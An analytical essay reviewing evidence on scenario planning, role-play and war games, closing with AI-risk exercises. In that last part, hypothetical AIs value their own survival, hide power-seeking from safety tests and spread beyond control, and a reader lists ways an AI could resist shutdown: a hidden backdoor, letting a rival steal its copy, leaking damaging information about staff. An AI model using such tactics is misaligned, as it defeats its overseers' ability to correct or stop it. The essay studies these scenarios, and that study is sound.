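Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper showed that detail makes a story seem more likely, even to professionals. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

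Some of this difference might reflect learning, if the first group hadn't thought of Poland. Learning can't account for the answers to the paper's best-known question, which describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. When 142 students compared two statements directly, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the possibilities and measured only how likely people thought they were.

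The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists on Canada and Japan estimated the chances of several futures, then worked through scenarios that broke those futures down in more detail. Afterwards they assigned too much probability to too many futures, and their estimates added up to well over 100%. For example, an expert who gives 50%, 40% and 35% to three mutually exclusive futures has assigned 125% in total, so at least one of the figures must be too high.

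The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas. They had otherwise forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, but they found so many scenarios believable that their forecasts got worse. This is strong evidence against using scenarios to set probabilities. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover possibilities, because an expert can overrate a future and still have learned that it is possible. But Tetlock supplied the futures, so his results don't show whether the experts would have thought of any of them alone.

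### Where the "30%" comes from

Consultants often recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that imagining that an event has already occurred increases people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, citing research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

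*Back to the future*, the 1989 paper by Mitchell and her colleagues, doesn't show that anyone became better at identifying reasons correctly. The researchers asked people to explain events, then counted and classified the reasons they gave, but did not score them as right or wrong. A team that lists 13 causes of failure instead of 10 has produced 30% more, but the three additional causes may be mistaken or already familiar to everyone in the room.

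The paper also gives a different explanation of why the method works. A premortem both moves the failure into the past and makes it certain. When the researchers separated these two changes, certainty mattered and the move into the past did little by itself. People who treated an outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with more reasons that described specific events. A team could probably get much the same benefit by assuming that its project will definitely fail next year. Asking people to explain an assumed failure seems to produce longer lists, but nobody in this experiment checked whether the lists contained anything new.

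### Role-play as a forecasting method

In a 2002 paper, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether people can predict the outcome of a conflict better by acting it out. He used six real conflicts, disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Some participants read a description and predicted what the parties would decide. Others played the people involved and negotiated with one another, and Green treated their decision as their forecast. He also asked 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, for predictions.

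| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong then tested a simpler alternative, which they called role thinking. In their 2011 paper, participants considered nine conflicts from each party's point of view but didn't act them out. Students got 33% of the decisions right, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, got 31%. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they got 60% right.

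The role-playing result is the best experimental support for the idea that opponents add something a person thinking alone cannot. The role-players had no more information than the people who only read about the conflict, so the improvement must have come from how they used it. The later paper suggests that arguing with other people mattered more than adopting their point of view.

Still, participants chose from a list of possible decisions. A group that invented a move nobody had thought of would have received no credit for it, so the tests measured how well groups forecast decisions, not whether they could discover new ones. The tests also covered negotiations among a few parties with clear interests, where role-play should work best. It may work much less well in a game about an accident or a technology that doesn't exist yet.

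### Whether scenarios make people less confident

Planners often claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar who had worked with Shell's planners, published experiments in which business students estimated ranges for quantities that mattered to them, such as a company's market share or profit margin. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios than before, which Schoemaker took as a sign that they had become less confident. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter others. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, and this helps them take seriously futures they would otherwise ignore.

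Three years later, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek got the opposite result. They asked psychology students to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had read none. The control group makes this design stronger than Schoemaker's, in which students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. But his students were estimating things they knew about, as managers usually do.

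Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they tried and failed to extend Schoemaker's finding in a similar experiment. They think the evidence is mounting against his explanation. The World Economic Forum (2023) also calls the results on overconfidence mixed, and suggests that the studies disagree because they used different kinds of scenario exercise. That may be true, but then "scenarios reduce overconfidence" isn't a safe claim about scenarios in general.

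A wider range is not always an improvement either. A manager who widens her forecast of market share from 20–30% to 5–60% is more likely to be right, but her estimate is less useful. To show that scenarios improved the manager's judgement, a researcher would have to compare many such ranges with what happened. People can also become less certain about market share without thinking of any new reason why it might fall.

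### Transport experts and real investments

The most realistic experiments used people with relevant jobs. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran one-day workshops in the United States at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants included transport executives, owners of haulage companies and government planners. Their advice would inform real decisions about roads, railways and ports over 30 years. The researchers wrote four scenarios in advance, assigned each expert at random to one, then brought everyone together to hear about the others.

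At the transport department, the experts judged 16 possible investments. Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55% of their judgements changed in some way, but the share they were highly certain of was 46% both times. At the port, 69% of judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Overall confidence barely moved in either case because many individual changes cancelled out.

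More than half of these experts' judgements changed, but nobody can say how many of those changes the scenarios caused. The workshops had no control group that answered twice without seeing scenarios, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People who answer the same question twice in one week often give slightly different answers, especially when they can choose among seven levels of confidence.

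Among experts in the port study who changed their judgements after working with a single scenario, advice about the real port tended to shift to suit that scenario. When the group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of changes overall. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69% went against it, compared with 53% overall. Some of this may be simple agreement with colleagues, since the experts filled in the questionnaire just after voting and discussing the votes. Either way, an organisation that shows its managers only one scenario is likely to push them towards plans that suit that scenario.

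Experts were least likely to change judgements they had been completely certain of. They changed only 37% of these, about half the overall rate. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the difference may be partly an artefact, because someone at the top of a scale can't become more confident. If the difference is real, scenarios have the least effect on the beliefs people never question, which are the ones a planner most wants to test.

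In the third workshop, at the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to particular projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later. After the experts saw several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for a more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%.

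This sizeable shift towards caution is probably the paper's most useful finding, but it is less certain than the reported significance level suggests. The researchers analysed 351 pairs of answers as if they were independent, but they came from only 27 people, and someone who likes flexibility for ports probably likes it for border crossings too. A lecture on the value of keeping options open might also have had the same effect.

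None of the three workshops measured discovery. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the agencies chose the investments, so the experts had little opportunity to add a new danger. Phadnis and colleagues suggest recording the reasons people give for their choices, which would come closer to measuring discovery, because someone may recommend the same bridge before and after a workshop but for a different reason.

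### Asking for surprises

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on the plausibility filter, planners' tendency to keep only scenarios that seem reasonable to them. The researchers recruited 264 university graduates through a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces that might affect deaths from COVID-19 in England or house prices in the United Kingdom, and a recent figure for those deaths or prices. They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The researchers randomly assigned them to give values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Some of the diagrams were simple and others complex.

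The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Instruction | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

For house prices, asking for "surprising" rather than "plausible" values roughly doubled the range. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of one word. For COVID-19 deaths it was only 0.29, and this effect is shaky because it came entirely from the simple diagram, where the answers varied so much (with a standard deviation of about 124,000) that a few people must have given enormous numbers. With the complex diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than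 "plausible".

The comparison between "plausible" and "probable" matters more for scenario planners, many of whom avoid probabilities because they think plausibility lets people consider stranger futures. Derbyshire and colleagues found no clear difference for deaths. For house prices they report a small one (p = 0.039), but they used a one-sided test, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08. Participants also described the two words similarly. So a planner who asks for plausible futures may get little more than the futures people consider probable.

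The remedy takes little effort, so planners might as well try it. But people who give more extreme numbers when asked for surprising ones may simply be following the instruction. They were also estimating a quantity that the researchers had already chosen. Someone who raises her estimate of COVID-19 deaths from 10,000 to 40,000 has considered a worse pandemic, but hasn't thought of a new kind of disaster. The researchers didn't test whether the wider ranges were better estimates.

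### Two attempts to change companies

For *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) ran full scenario projects in four organisations, each lasting about four months. Participants chose two main uncertainties, the researchers turned these into four scenarios with "realistic, but surprising plot lines", and everyone then tested the organisation's strategies against the scenarios. Before and after the project, 42 participants rated their organisation's agility on a scale from 0 to 6.

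The ratings hardly changed. The average differences on the four parts of the survey ranged from 0.06 to 0.11 points, and none was statistically significant. The sample was small, but the confidence intervals extend only about a third of a point in either direction, which rules out a large change.

The study by Chermack and colleagues doesn't show that scenario planning fails to make organisations agile. Participants filled in the second survey at the end of the last workshop, before they had time to act on what they had learned. There was no comparison group, so ratings might have fallen even without the project. A successful exercise could even lower the ratings, since managers who discover that their company is badly prepared ought to rate it lower. The researchers didn't ask participants what they had discovered.

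In 2002, Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright, two British management scholars, published a rare account of their own failure. They had run a scenario exercise for a company's chief executive and her senior managers, hoping to make them question their strategy. The scenarios showed serious threats to the business, but the managers avoided the hard decision that followed by putting it off, passing responsibility to others and playing down the danger. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, quote Hodgkinson and Wright's conclusion that the chief executive's behaviour and her relationship with her team "militated against our best efforts".

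Consultants who blame the client for a failure deserve some scepticism, and a single case offers no comparison. A later study by Wright and others compared a successful exercise with an unsuccessful one and offers an explanation that depends less on personalities. If scenarios show that the present strategy is in trouble but the team can't find a better one, the stress makes managers cling to it. The SIGMA games on Vietnam seem to have failed for much the same reason.

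Failures like this one are rarely published. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes the literature as full of apparent success stories, which appeal to advocates but don't show where the method stops working.

### Do companies that use scenarios earn more?

In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared the performance of British companies that did and didn't use scenario planning, in water supply and in computer consulting. Writers on scenarios often cite this study as evidence of a financial benefit. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by researchers at RAND, states that scenario use went with higher profits and returns on capital in both industries. But the review's bibliography includes a summary by another scholar, who describes the results for the water companies as mixed. According to that summary, consultancies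 that used scenarios had better profits and returns but did less well on customer-related measures.

Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018) used a better design. They scored firms in 2008 by comparing each firm's need for foresight with how well developed its foresight practices were, then looked at performance years later. *The ROI of Strategic Foresight*, a blog post by Futures Platform, which sells foresight tools, gives the most widely repeated figures. It says the researchers followed 83 firms to 2015, and that firms focused on the future can achieve up to 33% higher profitability and 200% higher market capitalisation.

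The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because Rohrbeck and Kum measured growth in market value. If the average firm's value grew by 30% over the period, growth 200% higher would be 90%. A firm that started at the same size would then end up worth about 46% more than the average one (1.9 / 1.3 ≈ 1.46). That would still be a very large benefit if foresight had caused it.

It is hard to establish that scenario planning makes companies more successful. Success may instead lead to scenario planning (reverse causation), since a profitable company can afford a planning department and a struggling one may close its own. There is also self-selection, because the companies that choose to use scenarios may already have better managers, more patient owners or a stronger market position.

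In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 40 are strong and earn a return of 12%, and 60 are weak and earn 6%. Three-quarters of the strong firms use scenarios, but only a quarter of the weak ones do, and the scenarios have no effect on any firm's return.

- The users are 30 strong firms and 15 weak ones, with an average return of (30 × 12 + 15 × 6) / 45 = 10%.
- The others are 10 strong firms and 45 weak ones, with an average return of (10 × 12 + 45 × 6) / 55 ≈ 7.1%.

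Scenario users earn about 41% more in this example, although scenarios are useless.

Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight in 2008 and performance in 2015, so the profits of 2015 could not have paid for the planning. But they could not rule out lasting differences between firms. If the firms that were strong in 2008 were still strong in 2015, the gap in the example would appear in their data too. Their score also covered all of a firm's foresight practices, so scenarios might not have contributed to a good result.

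Surveys that ask executives about their own success are weaker evidence still, because executives at a thriving company are likely to think that their planning worked. The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, surveyed executives at 500 organisations and compared those that said they had used foresight to turn uncertainty into an advantage with those that said they struggled to use it.

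A lottery would solve most of this. A researcher could offer a free scenario programme to 100 firms that want one, choose 50 at random to start now, and make the others wait three years. Because chance would decide which firms went first, strong firms would be about equally common in both groups.

### What the reviews found

The European Environment Agency's review covered 52 pieces of research and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about scenarios. It found no study that had thoroughly checked, after the event, whether organisations that used scenarios had chosen strategies that held up better. The few studies of effectiveness it found were generally favourable, but many relied on participants' own assessments, such as whether they thought their skills in strategic conversation had improved.

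The review also summarises two studies that come closer to measuring discovery than any of the experiments, because they examined the content of written scenarios. In 1999, an American commission on national security examined 20 sets of scenarios, 11 of which used Shell's method or a variant of it. All 20 tended to extrapolate from current concerns and rarely considered developments that would have surprised their readers. The commission's own main report, however, warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before September 11.

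In the other study, published in 2005, van Notten and colleagues searched 22 sets of scenarios for discontinuities, or sudden breaks with existing trends. Half of the sets contained none, which is a little surprising, given that scenario planners promote their method as a way to stop people assuming that tomorrow will look like today. Of the 11 sets that did contain one, ten came from groups that worked by discussion and intuition, and none came from a computer model. These counts also somewhat overstate how often the scenarios revealed surprises, since a discontinuity can be something people already know is possible, such as a stock market crash.

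Computer models may still help by finding dangerous combinations of conditions that no planner would have picked for a grid of four scenarios. The review describes workshops at a California water agency, where managers compared ordinary scenarios with probability forecasts and with a technique called scenario discovery, in which analysts run a model under a very large number of conditions and search for the combinations in which a plan fails. The managers rated scenario discovery the most valuable for planning but the hardest to understand. They found ordinary scenarios the easiest to understand, but got less of the information they needed from them. Scenario discovery can only find combinations of variables that someone has built into the model.

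In 2020, Frith and Tapinos published a "realist synthesis", a type of review that tries to work out how a method produces its effects and under what conditions. They state that they were asking how scenario planning works rather than whether it does. They began with four publications that listed its benefits, searched for supporting evidence, and added reflections from three workshops that Frith had run in England's National Health Service. Their final theory has eight conditions, such as support from leaders, and 15 mechanisms, such as having to state one's assumptions.

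The theory has so many parts that it can explain almost any result. If an exercise succeeds, some of the mechanisms must have worked, and if it fails, one of the conditions was probably missing. Frith and Tapinos also include Schoemaker's idea that believable detail helps correct other biases, which the later experiments have not supported.

They think only four of the 15 mechanisms may be essential to scenario planning: memorable stories, contrasts between scenarios, the persuasive effect of detail, and working out the consequences of each future. The rest, including detailed analysis and honest conversation, are common in other kinds of planning. This fits the history of Shell, where ordinary analysis produced most of what the planners got right.

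Recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a special issue of a management journal, calls scenario planning critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. Its authors include Schoemaker and Phadnis, whose experiments on confidence gave conflicting results, and Chermack, who had found no change in perceived agility. They know the evidence well, so their support deserves some weight, but it is a professional judgement and not the result of a trial.

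### An experiment that would measure discovery

To measure discovery, a researcher needs to know which problems exist, which of them the participants already knew about, and what the same people would have found by another method. A researcher can establish all three by using an invented organisation. A design team could write a thick file on an imaginary port, covering its plans, staff, contracts and rivals, and hide 12 flaws in it. Some flaws would come from a conflict between two documents, such as the emergency plan and the tug contract. Others would appear only if a rival or a customer acted in its own interest. The file would also contain harmless oddities that look like flaws.

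The researcher would then assign teams of five at random to one of three methods and give them all the same file and the same number of hours:

1. The first group discusses the port's plans and lists the problems it can find, with a standard checklist to help.
2. The second writes a set of scenarios, then lists problems.
3. The third plays a game in which some members run the port and others run its rivals, then lists problems.

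The first group is essential because people who spend a day thinking about a port will find flaws whatever method they use, and the study needs to show whether scenarios or games find more than an ordinary meeting would. Every participant should also list flaws privately after an hour's reading, before the groups start using different methods. If a flaw was already on somebody's list, the exercise didn't discover it, though it may deserve credit for getting the rest of the team to notice it.

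Judges who don't know which method a team used would score the final lists, counting both real flaws and false alarms. Suppose a scenario team lists 30 problems, of which 6 are real, and a discussion team lists 12, of which 5 are real. The scenario team has found one more flaw, but an engineer would have to investigate 18 more suspicions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how bad the flaw is, so the researcher should report both counts.

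The team has to be the unit of analysis, because people in one room influence each other. If discussion teams find 4 flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one flaw needs about 36 teams for each method:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1 / 1.5)² ≈ 35.3

An experiment comparing three methods would need 108 teams, or 540 people. Phadnis and colleagues studied three workshops, and Chermack and colleagues studied four organisations. Paying each participant £100 for a day's work would cost £54,000, which is expensive for a psychology experiment but cheap compared with the $250 million the American military spent on Millennium Challenge.

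Many management scholars distrust this kind of experiment. Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) quote the management theorist Henry Mintzberg, who objected in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how real organisations behave. They reply that experiments and case studies answer different questions, and that a field with almost no experiments needs more of them. Mintzberg's objection does apply to parts of this design. The port is imaginary and no participant's career depends on it, so the experiment can't show whether a junior manager would dare to mention a flaw in front of her boss.

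A more basic limit is that the designers can hide only flaws they have thought of, so the experiment tests whether people can find something new to them, not something new to everybody. To test the latter, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison in real organisations, using the lottery described above. Before the exercises began, the researcher would collect the organisation's risk registers, interview junior staff as well as directors, and ask outside specialists for their own lists. Judges could then sort each problem the teams reported into one of four groups: already known to the directors, known only to others in the organisation, known only to outsiders, or apparently known to nobody.

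Inspectors could check some of the problems straight away, such as whether anyone can work the cranes by hand. Others would concern events that might not happen, so the researcher would need to follow those for years and record the false alarms. The judges should finish sorting before any results come in, to avoid hindsight bias.

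## What AI scenario exercises have found so far

The organizers of exercises about advanced AI mostly wanted to teach officials about the risks or to learn what a government would need in a crisis. They did not design the exercises to measure whether players discover anything new. But they have published what they think they learned, and they describe their rules and players in enough detail for readers to judge where many of the lessons came from.

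### The exercises

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an unstructured exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. In the later version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", the designers' chart of which AI advances depend on which. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's. A facilitator then works out the results using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

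The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Its lessons come from structured questioning of the game's three senior facilitators, so they depend on what those three people remembered and thought important.

RAND runs shorter exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions of one called Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. Players act as senior officials advising the American president. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. A companion *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen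 and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of another scenario, Two Moonshots.

RAND's European branch held similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appears, which has few safeguards and which anyone can download and run.

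In the AI Futures Project's games, more of the parties have their own player. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players, including one who played the American president and one who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI improved at the pace of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which AI helps to build better AI and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which put its own survival above doing right by humanity.

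### Lessons the designers had written in

Many of the reported lessons follow from how the organisers set up the exercise.

| Reported lesson | Exercise | What the designers had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| AI races are destabilising | Intelligence Rising | The game is about a race between rivals |
| Cybersecurity is critical | Intelligence Rising | Cyber power is one of the scores that settle results |
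| AI could advance very quickly | Intelligence Rising | The technology tree fixes which advances are possible |
| Officials must identify an attacker quickly | Robot Insurgency | The first briefing leaves out who the attacker is |
| Essential services need backup systems | Robot Insurgency | The attack hits water and power |
| Acting against a national AI company is politically costly | European sessions | The government has funded FlowGPT's developer |
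| Open-weight models are harder to control | European sessions | The second turn introduces one with few safeguards |

These lessons may all be true, and officials may remember them better after an afternoon of play than after reading a briefing. But people facing an unknown attacker will naturally ask who it is, so the fact that the players asked is weak evidence that identifying attackers should be a government's first priority.

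Most of the lessons were also familiar to specialists. In 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where researchers later developed much of Intelligence Rising, published a mathematical model of how a race could lead AI developers to neglect safety. RAND based its European scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of existing research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily educational, so it can succeed even if players mostly learn what the designers already knew. They also say the game helps people explore possible futures, because players can try almost any policy. To support scenario methods generally, they repeat the claim that Shell used scenarios to do much better than its rivals after the 1973 oil crisis, which is the least documented part of the Shell story.

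Playing 43 games should help to find unusual ideas. If each group of players independently has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular danger, the chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.95^43, or about 89%. But the danger would come up in only about two games on average. The researchers asked the facilitators about *recurring* storylines, strategies and behaviour, so the answers could easily leave out an idea that came up twice in four years. Anyone looking for neglected problems would want a list of the things that happened only once.

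Smith and colleagues did better on this point. A notetaker recorded every session, and they usually report how many sessions an idea came up in.

### What players added

In the Robot Insurgency sessions, the players' most useful contribution was noticing that the responses they wanted to a Chinese attack and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise forces to stop it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the AI spread further. A government that guessed wrong in the first week could therefore lose the partner it needed a week later. RAND's designers made the attacker's identity uncertain, but players in all four sessions worked out why that uncertainty would be so damaging. They then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres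 that might be compromised.

Players in one session noticed that almost everything they had recommended depended on coordinating with companies and allies over telephone and computer networks, which an AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised. This problem resembles the one in Kahn's joke about Khrushchev telephoning an order to fire over a bad line. The players had found a gap in a plan, and officials could check today whether they have a secure alternative.

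It's hard to say who found any of this new, because Smith and colleagues don't describe any survey of the players' views before the sessions. By their count, analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. The organisers had picked these analysts for their knowledge of AI and AI policy, so they probably had many of these ideas already. The report also doesn't mention any government decision that followed from the sessions.

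All the players in Robot Insurgency were on the same side, with nobody playing China or the AI. The second turn was the same whatever the players decided in the first. The exercise could reveal gaps in the officials' response, but no opponent could surprise them with a move. RAND may run it again with players who can identify the attacker quickly. That would be a good test, because if they still couldn't agree on a response, attribution would be less of an obstacle than the first players thought.

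Shamir and colleagues report one result that depends on what players did as well as what they recommended. The officials in their exercise had no agreed threshold for when attacks using AI become a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding to it. Real cabinets may behave differently, but a government can easily check whether it has such a threshold. The officials probably knew they lacked one, even if they hadn't realised how much time they would lose as a result.

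The AI Futures Project's games do have opponents, and they seem to have produced more unusual observations. One participant compared two games. In the first, a cautious American government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the cautious one, but it had little to offer the Americans, who had more computing power, and the AIs won easily. During the second game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories even more important. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 30 months of production, one more month adds about 3% to it. If strikes destroy two-thirds of that stock, one more month adds 10%. Anyone who thought about it could work this out, but players may not think about it until they see the data centres destroyed.

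The same participant noticed that the companies' safety tests in the game had missed the AI's desire for power, because they mostly checked for obvious misbehaviour, which the AI was careful to avoid. The participant knew of no good real tests for power-seeking or persuasion. Researchers can check whether such tests exist, however realistic the game was. The tests' failure in the game is weaker evidence about real tests, because it depended on how the people running the game thought such tests would work. A participant in another game wished its results depended less on rulings the person in charge had to improvise.

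### A pause without the means to check it

The AI Futures Project makes the clearest claim that an exercise changed its authors' minds. After *AI 2027*, the group began writing a scenario about what the American government should do as AI becomes extremely powerful. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The group then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking whether the other side was complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. It says that writing out the plan "changed our current policy priorities".

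This finding is specific because the group names what was missing, when the plan would need it and what to do about it. Engineers can confirm that much of the technology is missing without believing anything else in the scenario.

Specialists already knew that verification was needed. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published a detailed proposal for checking whether countries were obeying limits on training large AI models. The group's account suggests that its members also knew the verification technology was immature, but they had apparently not checked whether it would be ready by the date they had chosen for the pause. They were in the same position as the port manager who knows how much notice the tugs need but has never compared it with her emergency plan.

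Writing the scenario probably led to the comparison, because the writers had to put the events in order. A project planner who started from the pause and listed everything it required could have found the same gap without writing a story, because both methods involve working out what must happen first.

The evidence that priorities changed is the group's own statement, made afterward. Its post includes no earlier draft or list of priorities, so readers can't tell whether verification went from absent to essential or only moved up a few places. The post's other examples, such as a plan to retrain workers whom AI has replaced, are deliberately simplified illustrations, so this is its only real case. In April 2026 the group was still working on the scenario, so the finding had changed a draft but was not yet part of a finished plan.

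The AI Futures Project warns that its method may leave authors more confident but still confused about parts of the story they skipped over, and too attached to one version of the future. It recommends using outside reviewers and writing several scenarios with different starting points. It also advises authors to ask whether each actor in the story has already done everything that serves its interests. One reader objected that this question assumes too much rationality, and gave tariffs and inconsistent export controls as examples of governments acting on a leader's whim.

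### Strategies nobody played

Adler pointed out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one could probably make better plans than he did in the role. Schelling's limit is especially severe here, because a human player can roughly match the abilities of a rival government's leaders, but not those of a mind that is supposed to be far more capable than any player.

Players also miss strategies that people could easily think of. In the less disastrous of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a company discovers that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against it, and a committee restricts the AI before it can react. A reader asked why Agent-4, which was in charge of the company's computer security, had not prepared for this. It could have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it in what looked like ordinary espionage, or leaked damaging information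 about the employees who wanted to shut it down.

One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in the group's war games, perhaps because of a "lack of imagination on the part of our players". He called the objection the best the group had received so far. He had already considered the general problem and left the story unchanged, because the AI might be much better at research than at office politics, and some of the proposed strategies might be too risky for it.

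The reader's ideas might not have worked, but they were ordinary tricks that spies and dishonest employees already use. One person found three of them by reading the story with the AI's interests in mind. This suggests that if a detailed scenario is published and objections are invited, readers can find things its authors missed in their games. This also costs much less than running another game, but the authors then have to decide which objections are good.

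The group's games and scenarios also influence each other. Its members say that war games, trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI informed *AI 2027*, and later games used the scenario's pace of progress. So if a game produces a crisis like the scenario's, that is not independent evidence that such a crisis is likely.

### An AI that played Russia

An AI opponent might avoid some of these limits, since it could make moves that people with similar training would not think of. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested one in a war game about the Arctic. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the part of Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under military escort.

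The AI created real dilemmas. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on invented but plausible-sounding legal grounds, and the players had to debate how to respond. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. This divided the players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

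Wolfe concludes that the AI performed well at forcing the kind of choices a human team would. But no human team played Russia, so the test can't show whether people would have done better or worse.

It also did not measure whether the moves were unfamiliar. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged whether the AI's behaviour was realistic, and they praised it for resembling what Russia had done before, so they might have rated a new move lower. The experts' main complaint was that the AI was too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, and it increased the pressure step by step in a way that players found predictable.

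Some of this predictability came from the institute's instructions. They penalised the AI for risking escalation, gave it no account of Vladimir Putin's personality, and left out Russian military intelligence. They allowed the weight of each Russian institution to change with events, but only by 0.1 at a time, which made little difference to how the AI behaved. Whoever writes such instructions can rule out surprises in advance, as an umpire can in a war game.

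The AI also made mistakes. It based its safety zone on a 1974 maritime safety convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy from Russia. An unfamiliar move from an AI may be a good idea or a factual error, so someone who knows the subject has to check each one. The safety zone was arguably both, since a real government might make the same false claim on purpose.

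One game with one model, which was already dated by then, is little evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming* (2025) describes similar war games, in which the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel have people play with or against AI characters, mainly to study how people and AI can work together. To find out whether an AI adds new ideas, researchers could give the same role to several human teams and several AI models, then ask experts who don't know which is which to mark the moves they had never considered and would take seriously.

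### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, so it can be graded. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, was surprisingly slow compared with the scenario, which had AI scoring 85% by the middle of 2025. Overall, the group estimates that real progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Counting each prediction separately gives a higher average of 75%, but the group considers that a worse measure.

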